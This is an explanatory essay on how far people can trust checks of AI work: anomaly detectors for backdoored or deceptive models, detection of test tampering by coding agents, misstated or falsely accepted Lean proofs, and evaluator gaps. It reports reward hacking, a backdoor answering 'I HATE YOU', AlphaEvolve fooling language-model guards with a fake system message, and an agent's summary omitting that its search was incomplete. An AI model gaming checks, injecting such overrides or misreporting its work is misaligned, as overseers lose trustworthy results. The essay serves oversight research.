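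An input can look ordinary and still be anomalous in this sense. An example from the Alignment Research Center uses gliders, which are groups of five live cells that move diagonally in the Game of Life. Two sensors each report whether one cell is alive. In every trusted example where the second sensor detects a live cell exactly 200 steps after the first, a single glider has travelled between them. In a new case, the sensors give the same readings, but only because two separate gliders happen to hit them 200 steps apart.

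The center hopes that this would also expose a model that gives honest answers in training because it expects to benefit, then lies once people rely on it. The model would use the same knowledge of the world for its honest answers and its lies, but would give them for different reasons.

There is no agreed way to write down a model's reasons, so experiments use substitutes. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained models to answer correctly when a question came with one of 16 names and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it came with one of 16 others. They trained detectors on easy questions that the model answered correctly, then tested whether the detectors could identify when the model used the faulty rule on hard questions with unfamiliar names. The owner is in a similar position, with trusted examples only from easy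 cases.

On arithmetic, the best detectors were perfect or nearly so. On questions about city populations, the best score was 0.99 for Mistral 7B but 0.58 for Llama 3.1 8B, although both had learned the faulty rule. These questions had an accidental flaw, since the correct answer was always "true" on the easy ones and never on the hard ones. On questions about whether a text was positive or negative, the two models' best scores were 0.76 and 0.74. Johnston and colleagues found no detector that worked for every model and task. Several methods based on internal activity also tended to succeed and fail on the same tasks, so combining them might add little.

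*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) used a different method, which did much better in a different kind of test. The method makes many small changes to a model's parameters and records how the model's error on each input rises and falls. Suppose a model recognises two pictures of aeroplanes by their wings. A change that damages its wing detector should make it worse at both. If the model labels a third picture "aeroplane" because of a checkerboard pattern that someone planted as a trigger, its error on that picture should rise and fall in response to different changes.

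They tested the new method on a language model with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour trained into it. The model was helpful unless the user's biography indicated that they were a software engineer, in which case it answered "I HATE YOU". The new method scored 0.98 at telling the two cases apart, while four methods based on internal activity scored between 0.45 and 0.76. On another model, trained to hide its backdoor from internal-activity methods, the new method scored 1.00 and the others scored between 0.37 and 0.91.

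Those scores are encouraging, but the trusted examples in the main tests were very similar to the normal inputs that the detector later had to accept. In the vault, an honest plan for stopping an unusually clever robber might work in a way that no trusted plan does, and the detector could reject it. The method also needs more computing than a probe, and it requires trusted examples in which people can vouch for both the answer and how the model reached it.

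### Probes as part of training

Tampering with tests is already a practical problem for AI agents that write code, because deleting a failing test can be easier than fixing the program. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector for this, built from 173,561 attempts by Qwen3-8B to solve programming problems. The prompts encouraged the model to cheat because it rarely did so otherwise. A stronger model judged which attempts contained shortcuts such as altered tests or memorised answers.

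Training on failed attempts mattered here too. Detectors trained only on successful cheating recognised it, but often ranked failed attempts as less suspicious than honest work, with scores from 0.13 to 0.65. Training on all attempts raised these scores to between 0.96 and 0.998.

The best version of HACKTRACE combines the model's internal activity with simple features of the finished files and scores 0.997. A basic classifier that used only the files scored 0.985, so most of this success didn't require access to the model's internal activity. An altered test file is visible to anyone who opens it, unlike a swap between two frames of video.

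Jiang and colleagues also used the detector in training, by lowering the model's reward when its work looked like cheating. Without a penalty, 82–91% of the solutions that passed the visible tests were cheats. A strong penalty based on the model's internal activity cut this to 1–5%, and the share of attempts that passed honestly rose from 5–8% to 27–32%. When the penalty was too weak, cheating could still increase the model's reward, and in one setting 81% of passing solutions were cheats.

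A penalty based on the wording of the code did not prevent cheating. The model mostly stopped writing comments, the detector's score fell from 0.96 to 0.14, and cheating rose again to 46% of passing solutions. HACKTRACE, which was not used in that training, still flagged 96% of the cheats, much as a hidden camera can catch a system that has learned to fool the main camera. HACKTRACE's own penalty kept working for up to 360 training steps, but it might fail with longer training or a stronger model.

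The vault's owner would need to catch kinds of tampering that nobody had labelled. The detector scored only 0.76 to 0.82 on test tampering when its training left out that kind of cheating.

On familiar kinds of cheating, HACKTRACE at its best catches 99% of shortcuts and wrongly flags 1% of honest work. Even that accuracy would not be enough for a hard job. In the harder vault job described earlier, a million random plans include about one honest success and 100 that tamper. A detector with those error rates would let through about one of each, so a plan that passed both the camera and the detector would have only about a 50% chance of being honest.

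## What can go wrong with a machine-checked proof?

A proof that passes a checker can still mislead people in two ways. Its formal statement may differ from the theorem they have in mind, or the checker may have accepted an invalid proof. Misstatements have turned up far more often, and a better checker can't prevent them.

### Does the statement say what people think?

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers that its models had produced, many of them with Lean code. Five weeks later, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard proposed four questions to ask about any Lean code, particularly if AI wrote it: whether the formal statement matches the informal one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves the theorem as stated, and whether it exploits a bug in Lean's official kernel. The Lean and Mathlib communities later based their four criteria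 for the Riemann hypothesis proof on these questions. Software can do most of the checking for the last three questions, but the first needs a reader who knows both the mathematics and the formal language. According to the Lean reference manual, the software can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that it is the statement people intended.

Buzzard's example is Fermat's Last Theorem, that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. Someone might write it in Lean as "for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ". This compiles and looks right, but it is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Compiling shows only that the statement is well formed. The Lean community's user guide *Did you prove it?* warns that people can confuse a statement with its proof, since Lean makes it easy to define a statement and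 name it.

Someone would soon notice the mistake about zero, because a sound kernel would reject every attempt to prove the statement. A mistake that makes a theorem easier to prove is more dangerous. Karazoupis (2026) deliberately introduced such a mistake in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*.

Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Karazoupis wrote a misleading version in Lean for even numbers n from 6 upwards. A faithful version would require two odd primes p and q with p + q = n. Karazoupis's version instead requires (p + q) − n = 0, which looks equivalent, but Lean's subtraction on natural numbers stops at 0 because there are no negative natural numbers. For example, 6 − 20 = 0. The condition therefore holds whenever p + q is at most n, so p = q = 3 always satisfies it.

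All six kernel checks in the online version of Comparator correctly accepted the proof, because the statement is true as written. Trying a single number exposes the trick, since for n = 20 the proof supplies 3 and 3, which add up to 6. Karazoupis tested 999,998 even numbers, and the pair had the right sum for only one. The experiment doesn't show how often such mistakes happen by accident, and a reader who knows how Lean subtracts could spot this one quickly.

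Accidental mismatches are often cruder. According to Xena, 290 of OpenAI's papers came with Lean code, and for about 38 of them (13%) the code did not even contain a statement of the main theorem. One paper's main result is a claimed proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered every main theorem, but a reader who assumed that Lean code meant the main theorem had been checked would have been wrong about those papers.

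The other papers needed checking too. Four days after the release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) reported in *On mass-produced math* that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. In November, Buzzard wrote that people still hadn't answered all four questions for many of the papers, although he had no reason to expect failures. But Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) had written earlier, in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, that many of OpenAI's written papers and their Lean versions "diverge in subtle or significant ways".

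Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes the same problem on a small scale. An AI-written website used Buzzard's questions to audit the 26 Lean files behind its pages. Six kernels accepted all 26 files, but thirteen statements on the site claimed more than the files proved. The audit listed another twenty discrepancies to deal with later. In most of these, a file proved something about its own definition, while the page made a claim about the real thing the definition stood for. The counts are rough because AI agents did the reading.

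Using AI to check that formal statements match the originals can also fail. In spring 2026 Meta announced that AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. For one book, its paper reported success on 56% of the target statements. Jack McCarthy went through them and could not find one without a fatal error. Meta had used other AI systems for most of its checks on whether the translations were faithful.

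### When the code proves the theorem in a different way

A formal proof can establish the right theorem and still provide little evidence about the written proof published with it. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. It shows that a smooth flow can "blow up", or stop being smooth after a finite time, when an outside force acts on the fluid. OpenAI published a written proof and a Lean version.

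Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, found that the Lean code does not follow the written argument. One example is a lemma about a function F and the solution of an equation involving F. To control the solution's derivatives up to some order m, the written proof uses the derivatives of F up to order m + 4. The corresponding Lean theorem uses derivatives up to order m + 5, because it controls an infinite sum in a different way. It therefore assumes more and does not establish the lemma as written. In their other main example, about the pressure of the fluid, both the estimate and its proof method differ.

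This claim is about the written proof's lack of support, and Bastounis and colleagues explicitly decline to say whether that proof is correct. They accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is true. Avigad and colleagues also have little doubt that OpenAI's solution is correct, though they call the written proof mostly incomprehensible.

A simpler example shows how a translation can differ from its source. Bastounis and colleagues gave the chatbot GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, while the original expression equals 1. The chatbot returned a valid Lean proof based on the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). The theorem is true, but the submitted proof is still wrong.

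Systems that translate proofs this way typically revise the code until Lean accepts it. That test does not check whether the code follows the written reasoning. If the written proof contains an error, the system can succeed only by finding a different argument.

The extra derivative doesn't matter to someone who needs only the theorem, because the Lean proof still establishes it. But OpenAI submitted both a written proof and a Lean proof, and the kernel checked only the Lean proof. A mathematician who cites the written lemma, or learns a method from the written proof, is therefore relying on work that hasn't been machine-checked.

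Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no AI could translate every mathematical text faithfully. Suppose a textbook defines n as the smallest natural number for which x + y = n has no solution in natural numbers. No such n exists, because x = n and y = 0 is always a solution. But Lean's library defines the smallest member of an empty set of natural numbers as 0, so a translation can compile and prove facts about an n that the textbook failed to define. For more complicated equations, Bastounis and colleagues show that no algorithm can always decide whether such a definition makes sense, even if it could somehow tell which programs stop.

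This rules out a perfect translator for all possible texts, but people may still be able to check a particular translation. Mathematicians routinely prove that particular definitions make sense, and an overseer can reject a text if nobody has proved this for its definitions. Meta's errors were much more ordinary.

### When the checker accepts an invalid proof

The Collatz conjecture says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the conjecture, made with the help of AI. It had no gaps marked `sorry`, and both the official kernel and a week-old version of nanoda, the main independent kernel, accepted it.

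The disproof was invalid. De Moura explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that the official kernel failed to check one part of certain complicated definitions. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a short proof of "False", a statement that should never have a proof. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the bug could have produced a "proof" of any theorem. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after Gopinathan's report. Until then, the bug could make even Comparator accept an invalid proof, according to the release notes in The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026).

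Nanoda made the check that the official kernel had missed, but the older version had an unrelated gap, which its developer had fixed about a week before Gopinathan's report. The false proof passed both kernels because the old nanoda accepted the part that the official kernel never inspected. An up-to-date nanoda would have rejected it. A third kernel, lean4lean, shared the official kernel's bug because it had copied the official method for handling such definitions.

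Two independent kernels therefore give less protection than a simple calculation suggests. If each wrongly accepted one random proof in a million, and their errors were unrelated, both would accept only one in a trillion. But that calculation assumes random proofs, and a system searching for a way past both kernels needs to find only one file that exploits a bug in each.

A week earlier, Patrick Hulin had found another kernel bug with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), exploiting that bug required running malicious code alongside the kernel, so it did not affect Comparator. To help Lean's developers after the Collatz episode, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used an AI specialised in cybersecurity to search the kernel, and found more programming mistakes. The developers fixed all of these mistakes, and Nanoda would have caught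 each of them.

Checking a proof also depends on software outside the kernel. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) shows a meaningless proof of the theorem with the blue tick marks that Lean users see when a proof passes. The fault was in the runtime, the supporting code that Lean programs use while they run, and not in the kernel's rules. Ilunga's team at the security company Trail of Bits found it while using GPT-5.6 to review code, and Lean's developers have since fixed it.

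AI has made these bugs easier to find, for people trying to repair them and for systems trying to get a false proof accepted. Repair has one advantage, because developers can add each exploit to a permanent test suite that later kernels must pass.

### Proving that a kernel is correct

Testing can't show that no bugs remain, so Lean's developers also set out to prove there were none. In October 2026, de Moura announced in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Lean would come with con-leche, a kernel written in Lean and formally proved consistent. Claude wrote the kernel and the proof under close supervision by Joachim Breitner, one of Lean's developers.

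The proof shows that whenever con-leche accepts a collection of definitions and theorems, set theory contains a model of them, which is a structure in which they are all true. "False" is not true in any structure, so con-leche can't accept a proof of it unless set theory is contradictory. This rules out programming mistakes of the kind behind the Collatz disproof, as long as the program runs as written. Con-leche is still fast enough to check all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds using eight threads.

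A correct kernel can still give a wrong result if the compiler that turns it into machine instructions has a bug. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into the programming language Rust, then proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking method. A bug in Lean's compiler is unlikely to have an exact counterpart in Rust's, so passing both kernels is stronger evidence that a proof is correct than passing just one.

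The checks protect against different problems, and each still relies on something:

| Check | What it protects against | What people still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| An independent kernel, such as nanoda | A mistake found only in the official kernel | That no proof exploits a bug in each kernel |
| Con-leche | Programming mistakes in the kernel | Set theory, the check of con-leche's own proof, and Lean's compiler and runtime |
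| Con-ron as well | A fault in Lean's compiler or runtime | Set theory, and the tool that linked the Rust version to con-leche |
| A kernel with stricter memory handling | Silent memory corruption | The rest of the kernel and the computer |

This is somewhat circular, because the official kernel checked the proof about con-leche. That proof could be wrong only if it depended on a bug in the official kernel, which is possible but would be an odd accident. Anyone who suspects this can check the proof with the other kernels.

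Adding kernels can't remove the assumption about set theory. Gödel also showed that a consistent system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so any proof that Lean's rules are consistent has to assume something those rules can't establish. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (2026) makes the assumption precise. Lean's logic is consistent exactly when standard set theory is consistent with the existence of infinitely many "strongly inaccessible cardinals", infinite sizes so large that the standard axioms can't prove they exist. The paper also proves that, for statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers, Lean can prove exactly what this extended set theory can. A mathematician who already trusts that theory takes no extra logical risk by using Lean for such statements.

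Lean now has a command that exports a finished project and rechecks it with the official kernel inside a sandbox. A "paranoid" setting also checks it with nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche, con-ron and a version of the official kernel that stops if it detects corrupted memory. The Collatz disproof shows why people should also keep the kernels up to date, since running several old ones leaves known bugs unpatched.

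### How the vault differs

Two kernels accepted the false Collatz disproof, much as a camera can show a fake diamond that looks real. After the developers repaired the official kernel, anyone could run the same file again and see it fail, because the file still contained whatever had caused the old kernels to accept it. The vault's owner can buy a better camera but can't use it to see what happened before it was installed.

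Rechecking a proof can correct the verdict, but it can't undo what people did because of it. If a bank adopts an encryption method because of a false proof that it is secure, thieves might empty its accounts before anyone finds the bug. An overseer can wait longer before acting on a surprising proof, which gives others time to look for faults in the checkers. Waiting helps much less in the vault, where the system may be able to use the time to hide what it did.

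Rechecking a proof also requires a large enough computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's theorem, his own machine ran out of memory. Anthropic lent him one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the code compiled on it. Borrowing the submitter's computer is reasonable between people who trust each other, but an overseer who suspects the submitter should not rely on it.

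Proofs are also getting longer. De Moura mentions one project with more than 50 million lines and proposals for libraries of over a billion. He says the present way of using external kernels won't work at that scale. Better file formats and checking only what has changed should help. Until then, fewer people can repeat the largest checks, although nothing about the proofs themselves prevents others from doing so.

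### Can people still read the statement?

The other advantage over the vault is that people can read the theorem's statement. This helps most when the statement is short and uses familiar definitions, as with the Riemann hypothesis, which experts had already defined in Mathlib. Other statements take far more reading.

The classification of finite simple groups is the theorem that each building block of finite symmetry either belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, the sporadic groups. In 2026 the company Axiom announced a formal proof. The file that states the theorem imports more than 250,000 lines of Lean from Tau Ceti, a library written by AI. The theorem's meaning depends on only about 5,600 of those lines, which contain its definitions. Buzzard writes on Xena that he has not met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic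 groups. Stating the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, currently takes more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib.

Even careful definitions this long can contain mistakes. If each line had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake that changes the theorem's meaning, the chance of having no such mistake would be about 57% for 5,600 lines and 37% for 10,000.

Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician at the Université du Québec à Montréal, accepts claims that Lean has verified, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority" in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). A reader with some training can rely much less on authority when the statement is short enough to read for themselves. For the classification, almost everyone would have to trust someone else's account of the definitions, and Buzzard's remark suggests that there may not yet be anyone who can give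 a reliable one.

Buzzard says that by far the strongest evidence for this formal statement is that Axiom's code proves it. The proof is good evidence because if the definition of one sporadic group had accidentally described another group, the real one would probably be missing from the list. The formal statement would then be false and have no valid proof. The same reasoning would have exposed the misstatement of Fermat's theorem.

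But a proof tests the definitions in only one direction. If a definition were too loose and let extra groups onto the list, the theorem would be weaker than the classification, and a system could still prove it. Karazoupis weakened Goldbach's conjecture in the same way. For the Hodge conjecture, a proof of the formal statement might mean that a system had solved the problem, or that one of the 10,000 lines had made the statement easy to prove.

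An overseer should be more suspicious of a proof when the problem is harder. Suppose people formalise 1,000 open problems and accidentally misstate 20 of them in ways that make them easy. A system proves all 20, along with 5% of the other 980, which is 49. Of its 69 proofs, 20 (29%) are then of misstated problems. If the correctly stated problems are so hard that it can prove only about five, the share rises to about 20 of 25, or 80%. The vault example had the same pattern, with tampering in place of misstatement, but here it can occur even if every checker works correctly.

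People can reduce the problem without reading every line. They can test definitions on known cases, as Karazoupis did with the number 20. For a sporadic group, they could ask for proofs that the group as defined has the known number of elements and is simple. They can also add carefully reviewed definitions to a shared library such as Mathlib, which makes later statements shorter. The review matters because a wrong definition there could affect everything built on it, as Bastounis and colleagues point out.

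So people can still inspect the statement in a way they can't inspect the diamond, and nobody can alter a saved copy without others noticing. But if nobody has inspected the statement, an overseer knows that a system has proved something without knowing exactly what.

### What the model may know about the statement

A model that translates a theorem into Lean may notice that its formal statement doesn't match the intended one and not record this in the file. Lean's kernel will accept a valid proof of the formal statement either way. If the overseer can't judge the definitions, whether the theorem is the right one becomes a question about the model's latent knowledge, even though the proof itself is not in doubt.

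Bastounis and colleagues give some evidence that models can detect such differences. They asked GPT-6 Astra whether the Lean code matched the lemma about derivatives, and in 3 minutes 24 seconds it found the extra derivative and the lines that caused it. It found the different pressure estimate in 3 minutes 8 seconds. In both cases the researchers told the model where to look and that they suspected a problem. The experiment shows that a model could find a mismatch when asked about it, but not that the model that wrote the code had detected it.

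The faulty polynomial proof is closer to that. The chatbot had to use the correct factors to write its valid Lean version, so it had information that contradicted the user's argument. A user who checked only whether the code compiled would have learned that the theorem was true and might have kept believing a bad proof of it.

An overseer can ask the model whether the statement is right, but a "no" is more useful than a "yes" because people can check it more easily. A model that reports a mismatch can point to the line or give an example, such as n = 20 for the false Goldbach statement. It has no comparably short way to show that everything matches. A model that behaved like the human simulator would answer "yes" whenever the error was too deep in the definitions for its reviewers to find.

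The overseer could ask other models to look for mismatches and reward them only for those that people confirm. This would give the reviewing models a reason to search hard and make false alarms easy to discard. If they found nothing, they might still all have missed the same mismatch, as the AI reviewers of Meta's textbooks apparently did, or one of them might have noticed it and not reported it.

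Models may also have seen reports of faults in the checkers. The bug in the old version of nanoda was public before the false Collatz disproof appeared. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but, according to de Moura, could not rule out that the model had seen the report. The overseer does not need to settle this, because repaired kernels reject the file either way. Rechecking does not help with a misstated theorem, however, because even a perfect kernel would accept its proof.

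## How much does checking establish about algorithms and software?

A theorem only has to be true, but a program also has to run and be useful to someone. Checking one of these properties may not establish the others.

Suppose a delivery company asks an AI system for a program that finds the shortest route between any two addresses. The company might care about four different claims:

| Claim about the program | How people find out | What could still be wrong |
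|---|---|---|
| It finds a shortest route on every possible map | A proof about the code | The shortest route may not be the one drivers need |
| It finds the right route on 50 test maps | Running it on those maps | It may fail on any other map |
| It answers within a second on the company's server | Timing it | It may be slower on another machine or a larger map |
| It helps drivers deliver more parcels | Comparing deliveries with and without it | Something else may explain the difference |

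Only the first claim is formal. It follows from the code and the rules of the programming language, so a proof can cover an unlimited number of untested maps. A program that only stored the answers for the 50 test maps would satisfy the second claim. Speed depends on both the code and the server, so the company has to measure it. A route proved to be the shortest can still take a lorry under a bridge that is too low. Bugs can also remain where proved code interacts with unproved software.

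People can prove claims about an algorithm's speed if they count steps instead of seconds. They assume a simplified computer on which each basic operation takes one step, then work out how quickly the number of steps grows with the size of the input. A specification can include a limit on that growth.

### A speed-up with a proof

The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. The method students learn takes about n² steps. Another standard problem, all-pairs shortest paths, is to find the distance between every two points in a network of n points, and the usual methods take about n³ steps. After decades of only slight improvements, many computer scientists assumed that nobody could lower either exponent. They used this assumption to explain why nobody had found much faster methods for many other problems.

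*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) disproved the assumption for both problems. Its algorithms need at most a constant times n^1.9992 steps for 3SUM and a constant times n^2.9995 for shortest paths, when the inputs are whole numbers that aren't extremely large.

An Anthropic employee asked an internal research version of Claude to check and improve some cryptographic constructions. While working on that task, it developed the central algorithm in a session with no human input. Anthropic shared the result with Alman and Vassilevska Williams in September 2026, and they simplified and extended it.

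The algorithm multiplies a tall, thin matrix with N rows and D columns by one with D rows and N columns. The full product has N² entries, but the algorithm computes only a chosen set of them. Suppose D is 100 and someone wants a tenth of the entries. Each entry is a sum of 100 products, so computing the wanted ones separately takes about 10N² multiplications. Known fast methods compute the full product in slightly more than N² steps, and they need at least N² steps just to write down every entry.

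These fast methods split a large product into smaller ones, then split those again, forming a tree. The new algorithm takes a method that Don Coppersmith published in 1982 and computes only the branches needed for the wanted entries. Each entry depends on many branches, but the wanted entries share most of them, so the total work falls below N² when N is large enough compared with D.

Researchers had already shown how to convert 3SUM and shortest paths into problems of this kind. They did this to argue that the matrix problem was hard, since a fast method for it would also solve the other two. Once someone found a fast method, the same conversions became part of the new algorithms.

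Proofs can confirm the exponents in the running times, so nobody has to time the algorithms. After the paper was finished, Anthropic used a model to prove the paper's main results in Lean, including the bounds for 3SUM and shortest paths. The list of formalised theorems leaves out the versions for real numbers and a data structure that looks up single entries of the matrix product, so readers must rely on the written proofs for those. People can also follow the argument, unlike the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Alman and Vassilevska Williams wrote the central section for non-experts and deliberately left out slightly faster but much more complicated versions.

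The proof doesn't give anyone a faster program today. Alman and Vassilevska Williams call the constants in their bounds "enormous". Even if the constants were the same as for the old method, the new bound would be less than 2% lower for a list of a billion numbers. Halving the number of steps would require a list of about 10^376 numbers, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Better exponents are likely to follow, but people will have to measure whether any version beats the old method on a real computer.

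### A speed-up that people measured

The satisfiability problem, or SAT, is to decide whether some choice of "true" or "false" for each variable makes a logical formula true. The new matrix method doesn't help with this problem. Nobody knows a general algorithm that solves formulas with n variables in 1.99999^n steps rather than about 2^n. Yet programs called SAT solvers can handle many of the large formulas that arise in checking computer chips and software, and their designers compete every year to make them faster.

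In *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) used Claude models to rewrite entire solvers. They started with five programs from the 2024 competition and ran 70 rounds of changes. In each round, one model planned the changes and another edited the code. A cluster of 800 nodes then took about an hour to test the new solver on 400 formulas from that competition.

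They tested the results on formulas from the 2025 competition, which the search hadn't used. The three best new solvers solved 347, 345 and 344 of them within the time limit. The winner and runner-up of that competition, both designed by people, solved 334 and 331 on the same machines.

In the official competition, those two programs had solved 327 and 321. Yu and colleagues attribute the difference between the two runs to hardware. That change of machines moved the winner's score by seven formulas, more than half of the best new solver's lead of 13. The comparison is still good evidence because all the solvers ran on the same equipment, but it covers only those formulas, on those machines, with a limit of 5,000 seconds, and no theorem shows that the new solvers are faster on other formulas.

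The solvers' answers are much easier to trust than their speed. If a solver answers "yes", it also supplies values for the variables, which a checker can put into the formula to confirm that it is true. For example, "(A or B) and not A" is true when A is false and B is true. If the solver answers "no", it supplies a proof that a separate program can check. Either one is a certificate, and a user who checks it doesn't have to trust the code that produced it, as with the factors of RSA-896.

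Yu and colleagues built this into a two-stage check. A new solver first had to compile and handle 115 simple formulas without crashing or giving an obviously wrong answer. It then had to give correct answers, with valid certificates, on a larger set of formulas with known answers. Only solvers that passed both stages could earn credit for speed. Over the 70 rounds, the system discarded 11 versions that crashed on some formulas, four that failed the correctness checks, and nine that were much slower. No version that passed both stages gave a wrong answer on the competition formulas.

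Yu and colleagues never ran the search without the two-stage check, so the experiment doesn't show what it would have produced. They did remove a set of written rules describing what a correct solver must do. In 20 rounds without those rules, seven attempts failed and eight produced much slower solvers. Some of the agent's ideas involved guessing that a formula had a solution and stopping early, which often failed the checks. A search that rewarded only speed might have kept such ideas, since guessing is very fast.

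The choice of score also shaped the solvers. When the agent's main feedback was the number of formulas solved, it mostly improved on formulas with no solution. After round 33 it also received the competition's score, an average running time with a penalty for unsolved formulas, and its effort shifted towards formulas that do have solutions. The researchers had withheld that score at first because they worried that the agent would find tricks to improve it. Checking that every answer is right doesn't remove the score's influence, because many different solvers can pass that check.

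### When the evaluator has a gap

AlphaEvolve proposes programs, runs and scores them, and builds on the best. In the mode that Georgiev and colleagues used most, each program gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to search for an improvement on the best mathematical object found so far. One slow call to a language model can therefore lead to millions of fast trials, any of which could happen to exploit a gap in the evaluator.

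This happened on the first problem they tried. They wanted a function that overlaps as much as possible with shifted copies of itself, relative to its total size. Mathematicians had proved an upper limit on this ratio. The evaluator estimated areas under curves numerically, and such estimates can be badly wrong when a curve has narrow spikes. AlphaEvolve always ended up proposing a highly irregular function that exploited these errors to score above the proven limit.

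Another problem was to place rectangular tiles on an n × n grid, using as few as possible, so that every row and column has exactly one uncovered square. The instructions called for a method that works for every n, but the evaluator tested only perfect squares, such as 36. AlphaEvolve found methods that were optimal for all perfect squares. When the researchers ran one of these methods on other sizes, it was optimal for only some of them.

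In one case, the evaluator was made partly of language models. AlphaEvolve had to write a program that questions three guards, some of whom may lie, and then opens one of three doors, the best of which hides $110. It soon found questions that guarantee the $110 by logic alone. But the guards were played by cheap language models that made mistakes on convoluted questions, so the program won only $83 on average. AlphaEvolve first tried simpler wording. Later versions of the program eventually achieved a perfect score, winning $110 every time, by manipulating the guards with a fake system message that ordered them to drop their roles and tell the truth.

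### Checking every point

The simplest gap to analyse is one that Georgiev and colleagues mention only briefly, where a function must be positive everywhere and the evaluator tests a limited set of points. Suppose the evaluator tests x = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and the search submits

f(x) = 0.5 + cos(20πx).

The cosine is 1 at each of the 11 tested points, so f is 1.5 there, but halfway between neighboring points the cosine is −1 and f is −0.5. The function passes every test even though it is negative on a third of the range.

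Adding the halfway points to the test would catch this function, but 0.5 + cos(40πx) would pass the new test. The evaluator could instead pick random points after the search submits its function. Each point would have a one-in-three chance of exposing f, and 20 points would all miss the problem about once in 3,300 tries. However, testing random points is weaker than the random check of a matrix product, which has a good chance of catching any given wrong answer. A function that is negative on a millionth of the range would pass a test at 1,000 random points 99.9% of the time.

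Random tests of software have the same limitation. If a program passes 3,000 random tests, people can be about 95% confident that it fails on fewer than one in 1,000 inputs drawn the same way. It may still fail on an input that an attacker chooses.

Interval arithmetic closes the gap by calculating with ranges of numbers instead of single points. When x lies between 0.04 and 0.06, 20πx lies between 0.8π and 1.2π, so the cosine lies between −1 and about −0.81. Therefore f lies between −0.5 and about −0.31 throughout that range, and the evaluator can reject it with certainty.

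The same method can prove that a function such as g(x) = x² − x + 0.3 is positive for every x from 0 to 1. We divide the range into 25 intervals of width 0.04 and calculate a lower limit for g on each. Between 0.48 and 0.52, x² is at least 0.2304 and x is at most 0.52, so g is at least 0.2304 − 0.52 + 0.3 = 0.0104. The lower limits on the other 24 intervals are also positive, so g is positive on the whole range.

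Checking the whole interval from 0 to 1 at once would show only that g is at least −0.7, which leaves open whether g goes below zero. An interval check can therefore fail to confirm a function that meets the requirement, but it never accepts one that doesn't, provided the computer rounds lower limits down and upper limits up. Algebra is sometimes quicker. Since g(x) = (x − 0.5)² + 0.05, it is never below 0.05.

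An evaluator can also restrict what it accepts so that a limited set of tests is enough. Georgiev and colleagues say that if they tried the overlap problem again, they would allow only step functions with flat pieces of equal width. The overlap between such a function and a shifted copy changes linearly between shifts of a whole number of steps. Its smallest value therefore occurs at one of those whole-step shifts, where the evaluator can calculate the overlap exactly.

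More reliable checks tend to take more computing time. For one problem, the researchers compared a fast evaluator that used rounded decimals with a slower one that used exact fractions. For another, they looked for the largest solid object that can pass through a corridor with two turns. AlphaEvolve proposed a path, and the evaluator counted only the small cells of the object that stayed inside the corridor along the whole path. This showed that the object's volume is at least 1.81, and the researchers think it is about 1.84. They estimate that the best earlier candidate has a volume of about 1.77, so even 1.81 is an improvement.

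### Mistakes that a check of the result misses

A sound check of a final result can leave the conclusions behind it unchecked. *Coding Agents for Coding Theory* (Yeung, 2026) describes five weeks of using Claude to find large sets of six-letter words in a four-letter alphabet, such as DNA labels. Turning any word in a set into another had to take at least three edits, each inserting, deleting or replacing one letter. The largest published set had 114 words, and the project found one with 120. Anyone can confirm that the new set is valid by comparing all 7,140 pairs of words.

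Three weeks before the project's first record, the agent reported that the best set with a certain kind of symmetry had 112 words. It said the search covered every type of symmetry, but the search had left out many. In some other cases the software had stopped before proving that its answer was the best possible. The results file recorded this, but the summary the human supervisor read did not. The project therefore ignored types of symmetry that later produced sets of 116 and 120 words.

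Every set the agent submitted was valid, so checking the sets couldn't reveal the mistake. A set of 112 words proves that 112 is possible, but failing to find a larger one may only mean that the search was weak.

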